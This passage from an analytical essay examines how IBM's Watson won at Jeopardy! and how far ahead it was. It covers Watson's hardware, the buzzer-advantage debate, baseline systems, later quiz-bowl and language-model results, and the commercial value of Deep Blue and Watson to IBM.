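Simulations were too slow for Daily Doubles during live play, so the team ran millions of simulated games in advance and trained a model on the results. The model could then estimate the effect of a bet almost immediately. The encyclopedia article *IBM Watson* describes it as a two-layer neural network like the one in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro developed in the 1990s. Murdock and Tesauro write that human contestants cannot match the speed and precision of these calculations. Watson's winnings therefore partly reflected its skill at betting as well as its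 ability to answer questions.

### Hardware and speed

Watson ran on 90 IBM Power 750 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory, according to slides by IBM Research (2010). The encyclopedia article says it had 2,880 threads, but this seems to be a mistake, because each of the 90 servers had 32 cores and each core could run four threads at once.

The team spent about two years improving Watson's accuracy before working on its speed. At that point, Watson took one to two hours to answer a question on a single core. Epstein and colleagues got the average below three seconds, at least 1,200 times as fast, by using about 2,300 cores and analyzing the text in advance.

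DeepQA was much easier to divide among processors than Deep Blue's alpha-beta search. Watson could score the candidate answers Argentina and Bolivia at the same time on different machines, because neither score depended on the other. A search of the whole collection could take 100 seconds on one processor, so the team also divided the text into 79 parts and searched them all at once.

Reading from disks would have been too slow, so Watson kept everything it needed in memory. The data took up less than one terabyte, according to IBM, but the team stored copies of some of it on several groups of machines. Watson was written mostly in Java, which sometimes pauses a program to clear unused data from memory. On machines with this much data, a full clearing could take over a minute, so the team arranged for these pauses to happen between games.

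A short clue could still end before Watson finished its full analysis. For these clues, Watson also produced a quick answer without searching for supporting evidence, which gave it a chance to buzz in time.

### What was specific to the quiz

In a 2011 talk, Grady Booch, a software engineer who studied Watson's design, said it had about 130 components and more than a million lines of code, including Java, C++ and some smaller parts. IBM could use most of these components, such as those for parsing, search, evidence scoring and answer merging, on questions outside *Jeopardy!*, and the framework for training the weights did not depend on the game either. The software that distributed the work among machines came from an open-source project for analyzing text.

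The game strategy and the programs for rhymes and other puzzles had no obvious use outside the quiz. Developers could reuse the methods for building the text collection and training the weights, but each new task would need its own documents and its own questions with known answers. IBM had 25,000 suitable clues for *Jeopardy!* because the show had been on the air for decades, but a new field might not have anything similar.

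In 2008, the team tested DeepQA on simpler factual questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of research evaluations. Without changes, it answered about 35 percent correctly. The team then added components from two older systems built for those questions and retrained the weights, which raised accuracy above 60 percent. Adding the components took only a few weeks. When the team repeated the test in 2010, accuracy rose from 51 percent to 67 percent. These results support IBM's claim that the design was general, but the new questions still had short factual answers, and the team could use components that other researchers had already tuned for them. IBM had also begun adapting DeepQA to medicine, which was a much bigger change.

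## How far ahead was Watson in 2011?

Watson answered far more *Jeopardy!* clues correctly than any other system with published results on them. Its lead over people was smaller. It beat former champions in about seven games out of ten. The best players probably knew more answers, but Watson made up the difference by buzzing faster and betting better.

### Past winners and Watson's progress

To find out how good Watson had to be, the IBM team went through nearly 2,000 past games. They plotted each winner's precision against the percentage of clues they answered, and called the result the "Winners Cloud". At its center, winners answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. In his 74 straight wins, Jennings answered 62 percent on average, with 92 percent precision.

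Ferrucci and colleagues measured Watson in the same way, on old clues that they had kept out of its training. At the end of 2008, when Watson attempted 70 percent of the clues, it answered about 70 percent of those correctly. By 2010, it answered about 85 percent correctly at the same attempt rate, above the team's target of 80. Its wrong answers per 100 clues had therefore fallen from 21 to about 10. The team went through eight versions between December 2007 and November 2010, and the later gains were smaller because the remaining clues were the hardest.

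The clues were also changing. According to Ferrucci, one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date, and the team found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002. The show had started making its clues quirkier and funnier that year. Results averaged over many years of clues may therefore have overstated how well Watson would do on new ones.

The figures for Watson and for past winners are not directly comparable. A human winner got credit only for clues on which they beat two opponents to the buzzer, so someone who knew 80 percent of the answers might have answered only 45 percent of the clues. Watson had no opponents in these tests, and every clue it attempted counted. It could therefore match the numbers in the Winners Cloud even if it could answer fewer of the clues than the winners could.

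### The practice games

Games against people are better evidence. IBM built a replica of the television studio, with the show's real lecterns and buzzers, and Watson played 128 practice games there. The show's producers supplied clues from episodes they had taped but not yet aired, so none of the contestants could have seen them. The contestants earned $1,000 for each win and $250 for second place. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, give these results:

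| Dates | Opponents | Games | Watson first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 – March 2010 | Typical contestants | 73 | 47 (64%) | 15 | 11 |
| Fall 2010 | Finalists and semifinalists from the Tournament of Champions | 55 | 39 (71%) | 8 | 8 |

Watson won 39 of its 55 games against these champions, or 71 percent, while three equal players would each win a third. Given the margin of error for 55 games, its true win rate was probably between 59 and 83 percent. It averaged $23,900 per game, while its opponents averaged $12,400. It was ahead before Final Jeopardy in 49 games, and in 30 of its wins its lead was too big for anyone to catch it on that last clue. One contestant, Greg Lindsay, won three games against it.

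Watson's win rate rose in the second series even though its opponents were much stronger, partly because it answered questions better and partly because its game strategy had improved. In most of the earlier games, Watson used simple rules for everything except its Final Jeopardy bets. By the fall, it had the full set of strategies for betting, choosing clues and deciding when to buzz. In the team's simulations, those strategies alone raised its win rate from 50 to 70 percent.

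### The match against Jennings and Rutter

The televised match combined the scores of two games. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. According to IBM, Watson and Rutter were tied at one point before Watson pulled away. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reported that Watson buzzed in and answered correctly seven times in a row in one stretch. By the end of the second game, its lead was so large that it was certain to win whether or not it buzzed on the last five regular clues.

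Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle of that war. The answer is Chicago, but Watson wrote "Toronto", followed by five question marks to show its low confidence. On an ordinary clue it would probably not have buzzed in, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer.

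A single match is weak evidence of how much stronger Watson was, especially since large bets can inflate the winning margin. IBM's team had also simulated 500,000 matches against opponents modeled on the ten players with the most wins in the show's records. Watson won about 71 percent of them, so by IBM's own estimate it had roughly a three in ten chance of losing the real match. Before the second practice series, the simulator had predicted that Watson would win 72 percent of the games, and Watson won 71 percent. However, the team had few real games against players as good as Jennings and Rutter with which to check the simulator.

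### Did Watson win on the buzzer?

On 13 January 2011, Watson won a short practice round against Jennings and Rutter, with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200, according to Inside Science. Nobody gave a wrong answer, so buzzer timing decided the round, as Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* pointed out. Many viewers of the televised match thought timing had decided that too.

Watson could not see or hear, so it received each clue as a text file at the moment the clue appeared on the screen for the other players. When the host finished reading and the light came on, Watson got an electronic signal and could press its buzzer with a mechanical finger. The blogger dreeves (2011) complained in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, on the day the result aired, that this gave Watson an unfair advantage in reaction time, though he thought the humans had an unfair advantage of their own.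 A post from UMBC, a university in Maryland, raised the possibility that Watson also had a head start. People find it hard to read a clue while someone else reads it aloud, so Watson may have begun working on the full text before its opponents had taken it in. The post left open whether that was unfair.

IBM maintained that the design was fair. Watson got the clue no earlier than the humans did and had to press a physical button. A human player can also listen to the host and time the press to the end of his last word, whereas Watson waited for the signal. David Gondek, an IBM researcher, told IT Jungle that the team left out speech recognition because the rest of the task was hard enough. This also put Watson at a disadvantage, because it could not hear its opponents' wrong answers.

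The IBM team's own estimates show how large the buzzer advantage was. Tesauro and colleagues used records of past games to estimate how often contestants tried to buzz in, including the times when someone else was faster. They also estimated how often Watson would be first when all three players tried:

| Contestants | Clues attempted | Precision | Accuracy on Daily Doubles | Buzzes won by Watson when all three try |
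|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 61% | 87% | 64% | 80% |
| 100 best | 80% | 89% | 75% | 73% |
| 10 best | 85.5% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 70% |

If three players were equally fast, each would win a third of the buzzes on clues they all wanted to answer. Against the best players, Watson won 70 percent, which left 15 percent for each opponent. Watson's speed therefore gave it about twice as many chances to answer these clues as it would have had if all three were equally fast.

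We can use the same table to compare what the players knew. On 100 clues, an average contestant would get about 53 right and 8 wrong, one of the 100 best would get 71 right and 9 wrong, and one of the ten best would get 78 right and 7 wrong. Watson in 2010, attempting 70 clues with 85 percent precision, would get about 60 right and 10 wrong. It could not have caught up by attempting more clues, because it got only about 70 percent right when it answered all of them.

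On accuracy alone, then, Watson was between an average contestant and a champion. Daily Doubles, which contestants answer without buzzing, support this. Even when Watson had answered all four previous clues in a category correctly, the team's model estimated its chance of getting a Daily Double in that category right at 75 percent at most. The ten best players averaged 80.5 percent across all their Daily Doubles.

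These comparisons are rough. The records show who won each buzz but not who else tried, so the human attempt rates are estimates from a statistical model, and there was little data on the best players. The team finished another version of Watson in November 2010, so the machine that played Jennings and Rutter was probably somewhat better than the one in these figures. Tesauro and colleagues did not report a simulation in which Watson had human reactions, which would have been the most direct test of the objection.

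Watson's speed was partly an achievement in question answering, because it could use its fast reactions only if it had found an answer and calculated its confidence by the time the host stopped reading. No earlier system had come close to doing that. But the score was not enough to conclude that Watson knew more than Jennings.

### The clues that were left out

The contest also left out clues with pictures or sound, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber to identify, and clues that need spoken instructions. In one such category, the host explains that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations and that contestants must name the states, so the answer to "Vain" is Virginia and Indiana.

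Ferrucci and colleagues called both kinds interesting problems for AI but outside the scope of the contest. They did not say how common these clues are. Leaving them out clearly helped Watson, which could not answer questions about pictures.

We can roughly estimate how much the lack of picture clues helped Watson by supposing that one second-round category in each game had consisted of them. The category's five clues would be worth $6,000 in total. Watson usually won about half of the clues, so it would lose roughly $3,000, and its two opponents would gain about $1,500 each. Watson's average lead over the champions in the practice games would shrink from $11,500 to about $7,000. It would still be the favorite, but it would lose more of the close games.

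### Other systems on the same clues

IBM started with PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four of its researchers had developed over six years. PIQUANT had been among the top three to five systems in the question-answering contests of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and then tested it on 500 randomly chosen clues.

PIQUANT got 13 percent right when it answered every clue. On the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it got 47 percent right, so it would have lost money even on those. Its documents contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so missing information was not the main problem.

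The team and Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar test on OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at the university. OpenEphyra got less than 15 percent right, and its confidence scores were too unreliable to help it choose which clues to answer. DeepQA was getting more than 50 percent right by September 2008 and about 70 percent by 2010. That made Watson about five times as accurate as either of the research systems IBM had tested.

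IBM also tried two simpler methods. One searched text for the words of the clue and took its answers from the titles of the documents it found. The other looked for names in the clue and searched a database for related names. The text search found more correct answers, but its confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The database method's scores were more reliable on the clues it could interpret, but it could interpret few. Watson needed both the text search's coverage and the database method's reliability.

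### The smaller lead on TREC questions

The gap was much narrower on TREC questions, which PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had been built to answer. These questions were simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. Systems had a week to answer 500 of them, could use the web, and were not judged mainly on their confidence. IBM's 2005 version of PIQUANT and Carnegie Mellon's 2007 version of OpenEphyra both scored below 50 percent on the TREC questions in IBM's comparison.

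DeepQA did well on these questions only after the team had added components from both systems and retrained it.

| System | *Jeopardy!* clues | TREC questions |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT (2005) | 13% | Below 50% |
| OpenEphyra (2007) | Below 15% | Below 50% |
| DeepQA, adapted to TREC (2008) | Above 50% | Above 60% |
| DeepQA, adapted to TREC (2010) | About 70% | 67% |

DeepQA was better than PIQUANT and OpenEphyra at their own task, so its lead did not depend entirely on training for the quiz. But much of its large lead on *Jeopardy!* clues came from IBM's years of preparation for them, which the developers of the other systems had not done. PIQUANT may also not have been the best TREC system of its time, and Ferrucci and colleagues report testing only one of its competitors, OpenEphyra, on *Jeopardy!* clues.

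### Wolfram's test of search engines

A few weeks before the match aired, Stephen Wolfram, whose company runs the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha, tried a much simpler approach. *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* (Wolfram, 2011) describes how he took a random sample from about 200,000 past clues and typed each one into several search engines. He excluded websites about *Jeopardy!* and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the titles or short extracts on the first page of results. Fox News' *Google Beats Bing at Jeopardy Computer Expert Says* reports that the answer appeared there for 69 percent of clues on Google, 68 percent on Ask.com, 63 percent on Bing and 23 percent on Wikipedia's own search.

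Wolfram also checked the full text of the top-ranked document, which contained the answer 66 percent of the time on Google and 65 percent on Bing. Some readers were puzzled that Bing's figure was higher than its figure for the results page. The employee who ran the tests explained that the results-page figure covers the text that appears on that page, while the 65 percent covers the page that the top link leads to. He added that the top link generally does worse, presumably because the results page draws on a greater variety of sources.

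A page of search results contains many names and a contestant has to pick one, so Google's 69 percent is not directly comparable to Watson's accuracy of about 70 percent. When Wolfram took the title of the first result as the answer, the best search engines were right about 20 percent of the time. A player who used this method on 100 clues worth $1,000 each would win $20,000 and lose $80,000. Some skeptics still took the closeness of the 69 and 70 percent figures as evidence that Watson was nothing special. A writer in The New Atlantis described it as essentially a search engine with some basic language processing added, and saw no remarkable innovation in its methods.

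The 20 percent figure makes IBM's baselines look weak. A rule that anyone could try in an afternoon did better than PIQUANT's 13 percent and OpenEphyra's less than 15 percent. The comparison was uneven, because the search engines could draw on the whole web while PIQUANT had only its stored documents. Still, the result suggests that another team could have improved on the published baselines quite easily. The hard part was getting from 20 percent to 70 percent, with reliable confidence estimates and an answer within seconds.

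In *If Google Played Jeopardy*, McGee compared the search engines with Jennings, who he said answered about 79 percent of his questions correctly. That is well below the 92 percent precision that IBM calculated from Jennings's winning streak, and McGee does not explain the difference. Jennings had to give an exact answer, whereas the search engines only had to display it somewhere on a page.

### A lead without a rival

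Watson was the only machine in the contest. Chess programs had played one another in tournaments for decades before Deep Blue, but nobody held a *Jeopardy!* tournament for computers. Apart from Wolfram's test, the evidence for Watson's lead over other systems comes from baselines that IBM ran, in one case with Carnegie Mellon.

Those baselines probably make the lead look larger than it was. IBM spent only four weeks adapting PIQUANT and did very little to adapt OpenEphyra, and Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that both would have improved with more work. The two systems also dated from 2005 to 2007, so comparing them with the Watson of 2010 counts several years of progress as part of the lead. The researchers best placed to compete, at Carnegie Mellon, were working with IBM.

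The amount of work that went into Watson may be a better guide to how hard it would have been to match. A core team of about 20 people worked on it for about three years before the 2010 results, which is up to 60 person-years. PIQUANT took about 24. Another large company could have funded a project of Watson's size, but none is known to have tried, so we don't know how close one would have come by 2011.

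## How long did others take to match Watson at quiz questions?

Nobody has repeated the televised contest with another machine, so how long others took to match Watson depends on which substitute we accept. The closest substitute is accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues when a system has to answer every one. Two chatbots matched Watson on this measure in a comparison published in September 2023, twelve years and eight months after the match. Untested systems may have been good enough some years earlier. In quiz bowl, a related game, a computer beat Ken Jennings less than five years after the Watson match.

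### Open-source versions of DeepQA

IBM had published enough about DeepQA for outsiders to try rebuilding it. *Modeling of the Question Answering Task in the YodaQA System* (Baudiš and Šedivý, 2015) describes an open-source system from the Czech Technical University in Prague. YodaQA answered questions in much the same stages as Watson, with Wikipedia and two databases as its sources. Its developers kept handwritten rules to about ten.

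YodaQA's tests used the simpler TREC questions instead of *Jeopardy!* clues. On a set of 430 questions, edited to remove ambiguous and outdated ones, its first answer was right 32.6 percent of the time. The right answer was somewhere on its list for 79.3 percent of the questions, so in about 70 percent of its failures YodaQA had found the answer but ranked another higher. On unedited TREC questions it got 25.1 percent right, while IBM's adapted DeepQA had reached 67 percent.

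However, Baudiš and Šedivý also list a hand-built system from 2003 that scored 68.5 percent on TREC questions. The two high scores may come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that DeepQA was never clearly ahead of the best older systems on this simpler task.

Students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte built a closer copy, called Watsonsim, and tested it on *Jeopardy!* clues. Gallagher, Zadrozny and colleagues (2014) report in *Watsonsim* that after one semester, the program's first answer was right for 18.7 percent of 1,000 clues. That was no better than Wolfram's rule of taking the title of the first search result, and this early version also took most of its answers from page titles. The right answer was among its candidates for only 49.7 percent of clues, compared with about 85 percent for Watson.

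*Empirical methods in an open domain question answering system* (Gallagher, 2015) reports that Watsonsim was answering 41 percent of questions correctly by 2015. Seventeen people had contributed over two years, though Gallagher wrote 86 percent of the code. The team ran more than 5,600 experiments, about as many as IBM had run by 2010, but on a cluster with only 40 processor cores.

At 41 percent, Watsonsim was about as accurate as DeepQA had been in the first half of 2008. IBM's published methods had helped a small student project double the score of a simple search rule, but it was still far below Watson's 70 percent. Watsonsim could also use Microsoft's Bing, whereas Watson had no internet connection. Gallagher left out the ability to skip questions, which had let Watson profit from what it knew, because no money depended on Watsonsim's answers.

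### How quiz bowl differs from *Jeopardy!*

Quiz bowl is a competition for school and university teams. A moderator reads out a question several sentences long, and players may interrupt at any word. The clues begin with obscure facts and become easier. An example in *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) starts with a clue about an opera whose librettist, at the premiere, played a character who asks for a glass of wine. The last clue is that Mozart wrote the opera and it is named for an enchanted woodwind instrument. An expert might answer "The Magic Flute" after the first sentence, and many other people could answer after the last.

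On *Jeopardy!*, players who know the answer compete on reflexes once the host has finished reading, which Rodriguez and colleagues argue favored Watson. In quiz bowl, the player who needs fewer clues can answer first, so fast reactions help only when both sides recognize the answer from the same clue.

Quiz bowl is easier for a computer in other ways. Each question contains several clues to the same answer, and nearly all the answers have their own Wikipedia articles, so a program can choose from a fixed list. *Jeopardy!* has more puns and puzzles, and a clue is usually a single sentence. A win at quiz bowl is good evidence that a system knows a lot and can judge when to answer, but weaker evidence that it could have matched Watson on *Jeopardy!*

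### QANTA's matches

Researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Colorado built a quiz-bowl system called QANTA. Its two main parts are a guesser, which ranks the possible answers after each word of the question, and a buzzer, which then decides whether to interrupt or wait. Before QANTA played Jennings, its developers had given it the Wikipedia pages for all the answers to past quiz-bowl questions and were adding every page linked to those, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2015).

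QANTA beat Jennings in Seattle on 2 October 2015. *Computerized Question-Answering System Built by UMD, UC Boulder Bests "Jeopardy!" Champion* (2015), an announcement from Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS, gives the score as 300 to 160. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ* gives Jennings 165 points.

QANTA also played three exhibition matches at the annual American high school championship. It faced four top-ranked players in the first, according to the University of Maryland's *Question* (2015), and a volunteer team of students in the last, according to UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017).

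| Match | QANTA | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| High school championship, 2015 | 200 | 200 |
| Ken Jennings, October 2015 | 300 | 160 |
| High school championship, 2016 | 145 | 345 |
| High school championship, 2017 | 260 | 215 |
| Total | 905 | 920 |

QANTA's results were about even overall, although the researchers redesigned it before the 2017 match and the opponents varied. The win over Jennings looks less impressive given the heavy defeat a few months later.

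One of QANTA's later guessers relied heavily on the easy clues that come late in a question. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on 2,151 questions. It could not answer 386 of them, because their answers had never appeared in its training questions. On the other 1,765, it was right 13 percent of the time after the first sentence and 73 percent of the time by the end.

### Studio Ousia's win in 2017

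In December 2017, the machine-learning conference NIPS hosted a quiz-bowl contest for computers. A system from the Tokyo company Studio Ousia won, answering 85 percent of questions correctly, against 67.5 percent for the runner-up (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018, *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System*). In simulated matches under quiz-bowl rules, the winning system beat the next two by 1,220 points to 60 and 1,145 to 105.

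The system's main neural network turned each word of a question, and each Wikipedia subject mentioned in it, into a list of 300 numbers. It averaged the lists for the words, did the same for the subjects, and added the two averages to get one list, v, for the whole question. Every possible answer had a list of its own, a. The network multiplied the matching numbers in a and v and added up the products, written a·v. It then turned these totals into probabilities:

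probability of answer a = e^(a·v) / (the sum of e^(a′·v) over all possible answers a′)

The developers had taken the starting lists from a model that was trained on Wikipedia and gives related subjects similar lists. If a question mentions Gregor Samsa, for example, v moves closer to the list for Franz Kafka, who wrote about him.

A second network predicted the type of answer, such as a person or a place. The system also calculated 32 scores from keyword searches, and another trained model combined all these results to rank the possible answers. The system was still a pipeline like DeepQA, but it learned more of its parts from data. In the developers' own tests, the two networks alone got 34 percent right after one sentence and 89 percent after the full question. Adding the searches raised this to 56 and 97 percent.

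The 97 percent is higher than the contest score of 85 percent, probably in part because the developers had removed from their own tests every question whose answer occurred fewer than five times in their data.

At the same conference, the system beat a team of six human experts by 425 to 200. The team included Raj Dhuwalia, a *Jeopardy!* champion, and David Farris, a three-time national quiz champion. An early version had lost to a high school team in 2016, so the system had improved quickly. But Yamada and colleagues report only one match against these experts and no test on *Jeopardy!* clues.

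Such systems also had a weakness that ordinary quiz-bowl questions do not expose. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an experiment in which question writers could see, as they wrote, what a computer would answer and why. The questions they wrote were much harder for computers but no harder for people.

### Neural networks on *Jeopardy!* clues

A direct comparison with Watson requires systems tested on *Jeopardy!* clues. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) published 140,461 of them in *SearchQA*, each with about 50 short extracts from Google's search results. Programs had to pick the answer out of the extracts but didn't have to find any documents. The researchers kept only clues whose answers had at most three words and appeared in the extracts, so a perfect score was possible.

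A neural network gave every word in the extracts a score, added up the scores for repeated words, and picked the word with the highest total. It was right on 41.3 percent of clues with one-word answers, compared with 12.7 percent for a simple rule based on word frequencies. Thirteen master's students, in two groups, also chose answers from the extracts. The group that saw only clues with one-word answers got 67 percent right, and the group whose clues could also have longer answers got 43 percent.

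The students are a poor substitute for champions. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), an account of a later contest between computers and trivia experts, criticizes comparisons that use unskilled people. Watson is a clearer comparison. The neural network had an easier task, because Google did the search and the hardest clues were removed, yet it scored far below Watson's 70 percent. Six years after the match, this new method was not yet close to matching DeepQA at quiz questions.

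### Why language models no longer needed the pipeline

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Chile has its longest land border with Argentina." From the words before "Argentina", the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If it gives "Argentina" a probability p, the penalty for its prediction is

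penalty = −ln p

At p = 0.2 the penalty is about 1.6, and at p = 0.9 it is about 0.1. After each prediction, the training program changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

Learning facts helps a model predict the next word. After "Chile's longest border is with", a model that has learned only grammar can predict that a country probably comes next, but it must also have learned the fact to give Argentina a high probability. Training on trillions of words therefore stores many facts in the model's weights. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

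IBM had to write separate programs for several tasks that the model learns through this training. After a clue about "this country", the model gives low probabilities to words that are not countries, so it doesn't need Watson's answer-type scorers. Training texts express the same fact in many ways, so the model learns to handle different wordings without a separate grammar scorer. It also doesn't need a search engine, because it can use facts stored in its weights. Developers can use the same model for translation, programming or customer support, so nobody has to pay for a special quiz machine.

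This generality requires far more text. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a freely available model trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimate that this is about 70 terabytes of text, 1,400 times the size of Watson's collection. The finished model fits in a 9-gigabyte file, less than a fifth of the size of Watson's collection. It cannot reproduce most of its training text, and it stores no documents it could cite as evidence for an answer.

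Some of Watson's steps still appear in instructions for language models. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a study of ways to improve such instructions, includes one for *Jeopardy!* clues that tells a small model to identify the required answer type first.

### Language models reach Watson's accuracy

*An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (O'Leary, 2023) compared Watson with ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard on the clues from the 2011 match. Watson's first answer was right for 75.4 percent of all contest clues, and for 94.1 percent of those where its confidence was high enough to answer. According to Noever and McKee, both chatbots matched or beat Watson.

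Two games have at most 122 clues, so Watson's 75.4 percent has a margin of error of about eight points. It is therefore consistent with the 70 percent IBM measured on many more clues in 2010. With so few clues, the comparison can show that the chatbots were roughly level with Watson, but not that they were slightly better.

In August 2026, Noever and McKee published a much larger test. They ran Qwen2.5-14B on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from Anthropic, on two samples of 300 clues each. Both models had to answer every clue.

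| Model | Clues | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | All seasons | 529,939 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Aired from 2025 | 8,950 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sample from all seasons | 300 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sample aired from 2025 | 300 | 95% |

Claude's margin of error is about 2.5 points, so it was clearly more accurate than Watson. Qwen was close to Watson's level. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it nearly matched the official wording, and they estimate that a more lenient judge would add three to five points. That would put Qwen between 70 and 72 percent, level with Watson's 2010 tests but a little below its score in the match. Qwen needed less than a second per clue on one workstation graphics card, while Watson used 90 servers.

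Qwen got 88 percent of science clues right, but only 58 percent of wordplay clues and 48 percent of Final Jeopardy clues. Its score fell only slightly with dollar value, from 71 percent on easy clues to 64 percent on hard ones. Noever and McKee conclude that language models have largely solved understanding oddly worded clues. The evidence for this is weak, because clues can also have high dollar values when they ask about obscure facts, and a model trained on trillions of words may know more of those than people do.

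### Were the clues in the training data?

Fans of Jeopardy! have put hundreds of thousands of old clues and answers online, and developers train language models on text from the web, so a model might have memorized a clue and its answer. This problem is especially serious for the 2023 comparison, because the clues from Watson's 2011 match had been public for twelve years. It is impossible to tell from that comparison whether a model remembered the clues or knew the facts.

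The best test for memorization uses clues that aired after a model's training ended. On such clues, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 67 to 65 percent. If it had been relying mainly on memorized clues, the fall would have been much larger. Its accuracy was also about the same for most broadcast years from the late 1990s onward, although older clues have had more time to spread online.

The test is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.8. Noever and McKee started the test period in 2025 because Qwen's training had ended by then. Claude is a newer model, and they don't say when its training ended, so some of the 2025 clues could have been in its training data. Memorization helped Qwen so little that it seems unlikely to explain a 20-point advantage over Watson. Still, a clean test would use clues that aired after Claude's training ended.

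New clues can also resemble old ones, since quiz writers keep returning to the same presidents, capitals and novels. In quiz bowl, Rodriguez and colleagues found that every model did better on answers that had appeared more often in its training questions. Testing on new clues does not remove this advantage. But Watson had it too, because IBM trained it on about 25,000 old clues. Human contestants who study past games also have it.

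In practice games, Watson beat champions on clues from episodes that had not yet aired, so Noever and McKee exaggerate when they write that it would score zero on clues written after IBM built it. Its stored text would not have helped with questions about later events, but most *Jeopardy!* clues are about older facts.

### Knowing when not to answer

Watson needed good confidence scores because it had the right answer to only about 70 percent of the clues. It could skip 30 clues in 100 and still get about 60 right, losing only about 10 right answers. Qwen had 67 right answers in all, so to do equally well it could lose only about 7, which would require slightly better confidence scores than Watson's.

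Claude could beat Watson's precision without confidence scores, even if it attempted every clue. At 95 percent precision, it would get 66 or 67 right out of 70 clues chosen at random, or 95 out of all 100. Good confidence scores would still help it with bets and with the few clues it doesn't know.

Noever and McKee made every model answer every clue, so their results do not show how well the models can tell when they are right. Two other studies give some reason to doubt that models do this well. O'Leary found that ChatGPT and Bard could give conflicting answers when asked the same clue again. Rodriguez and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to interrupt a quiz bowl question with an answer, using a measure that estimates how often a system would beat human players to the right answer. With the same guesser, perfect timing scored 0.50, a trained neural network scored 0.30, and a fixed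 confidence threshold scored only 0.01 because it interrupted too early.

### The lag by each criterion

The dates for language models are when researchers published their tests. An earlier model might have matched Watson before 2023, but researchers had little reason to stage another match once general models could answer trivia questions. The true lag in accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues could therefore be several years shorter than the dates suggest.

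Within five to seven years, small teams could build systems that beat strong quiz-bowl players, but quiz bowl had longer questions and a fixed list of answers, so those dates may be too early. For the task Watson performed, the best-supported figure is twelve years and eight months, though it is an upper estimate. All the lags below start from the match in January 2011.

| Matching criterion | Met by | Date | Lag | Main weakness |
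|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepQA's accuracy on TREC questions | Hand-built system, 68.5% | 2003 | None | Simpler questions, perhaps not the same set |
| Win over Jennings at any quiz | QANTA, 300–160 | October 2015 | 4 years 9 months | One match at a different game |
| Win over a team of quiz experts | Studio Ousia, 425–200 | December 2017 | 6 years 11 months | One match, with answers from a fixed list |
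| Watson's accuracy on its own match clues | ChatGPT and Bard | September 2023 | 12 years 8 months | At most 122 clues, all long public |
| Clearly higher accuracy on recent clues | Claude Opus 4.8, 95% | August 2026 | 15 years 7 months | 300 clues, some perhaps in the training data |
| Win over champions in a televised *Jeopardy!* match | Nobody | – | Over 15 years | No known attempt |

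## What did IBM earn from its two victories?

IBM got cheap publicity from Deep Blue and then closed the project. It tried to build a large business from Watson, spent billions of dollars, and fell far short of its chief executive's hopes. Nobody outside IBM can calculate a profit for either system, because IBM does not report Watson's results separately and no one has isolated Deep Blue's effect on its sales.

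### Deep Blue's prize money and publicity

The 1997 match had a prize fund of $1.1 million, of which the winner got $700,000 and the loser $400,000. IBM sponsored the match, so it won back most of its own money. Two days after the match, Shenoy reported in *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer* that IBM would put the prize into new research and had spent about $5 million on staging the event. That figure doesn't include the cost of the chess team, which IBM had been paying since 1989.

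The match was on the cover of *Newsweek* and the front page of the *New York Times*. IBM's press room had space for 90 people, but more than 300 journalists received accreditation, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. IBM used the result in its advertising the same month, under the headline *After 261 Moves I'm Looking for a More Permanent Position* (1997).

Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, wrote that experts valued the publicity at $200 million, which would be 40 times the event's $5 million cost. He did not name the experts or explain their method. Such estimates usually measure what the same amount of advertising would have cost, not how much extra income the publicity produced. Keene also reported 22 million hits on the internet in the last hour of play, which is hard to reconcile with Shenoy's figure of a million hits a day on the match website. The publicity was clearly worth more than the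 event cost, but the $200 million figure is little better than a guess.

### The effect on IBM's share price

IBM's shares rose by $3 to a record $170.50 after Deep Blue's victory, The Irish Times' *IBM savours Deep Blue win* reported. With about 490 million shares at the time, the 1.8 percent rise added roughly $1.5 billion to IBM's market value. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says the publicity added billions, but even crediting the match with $1.5 billion assumes that it caused the whole rise.

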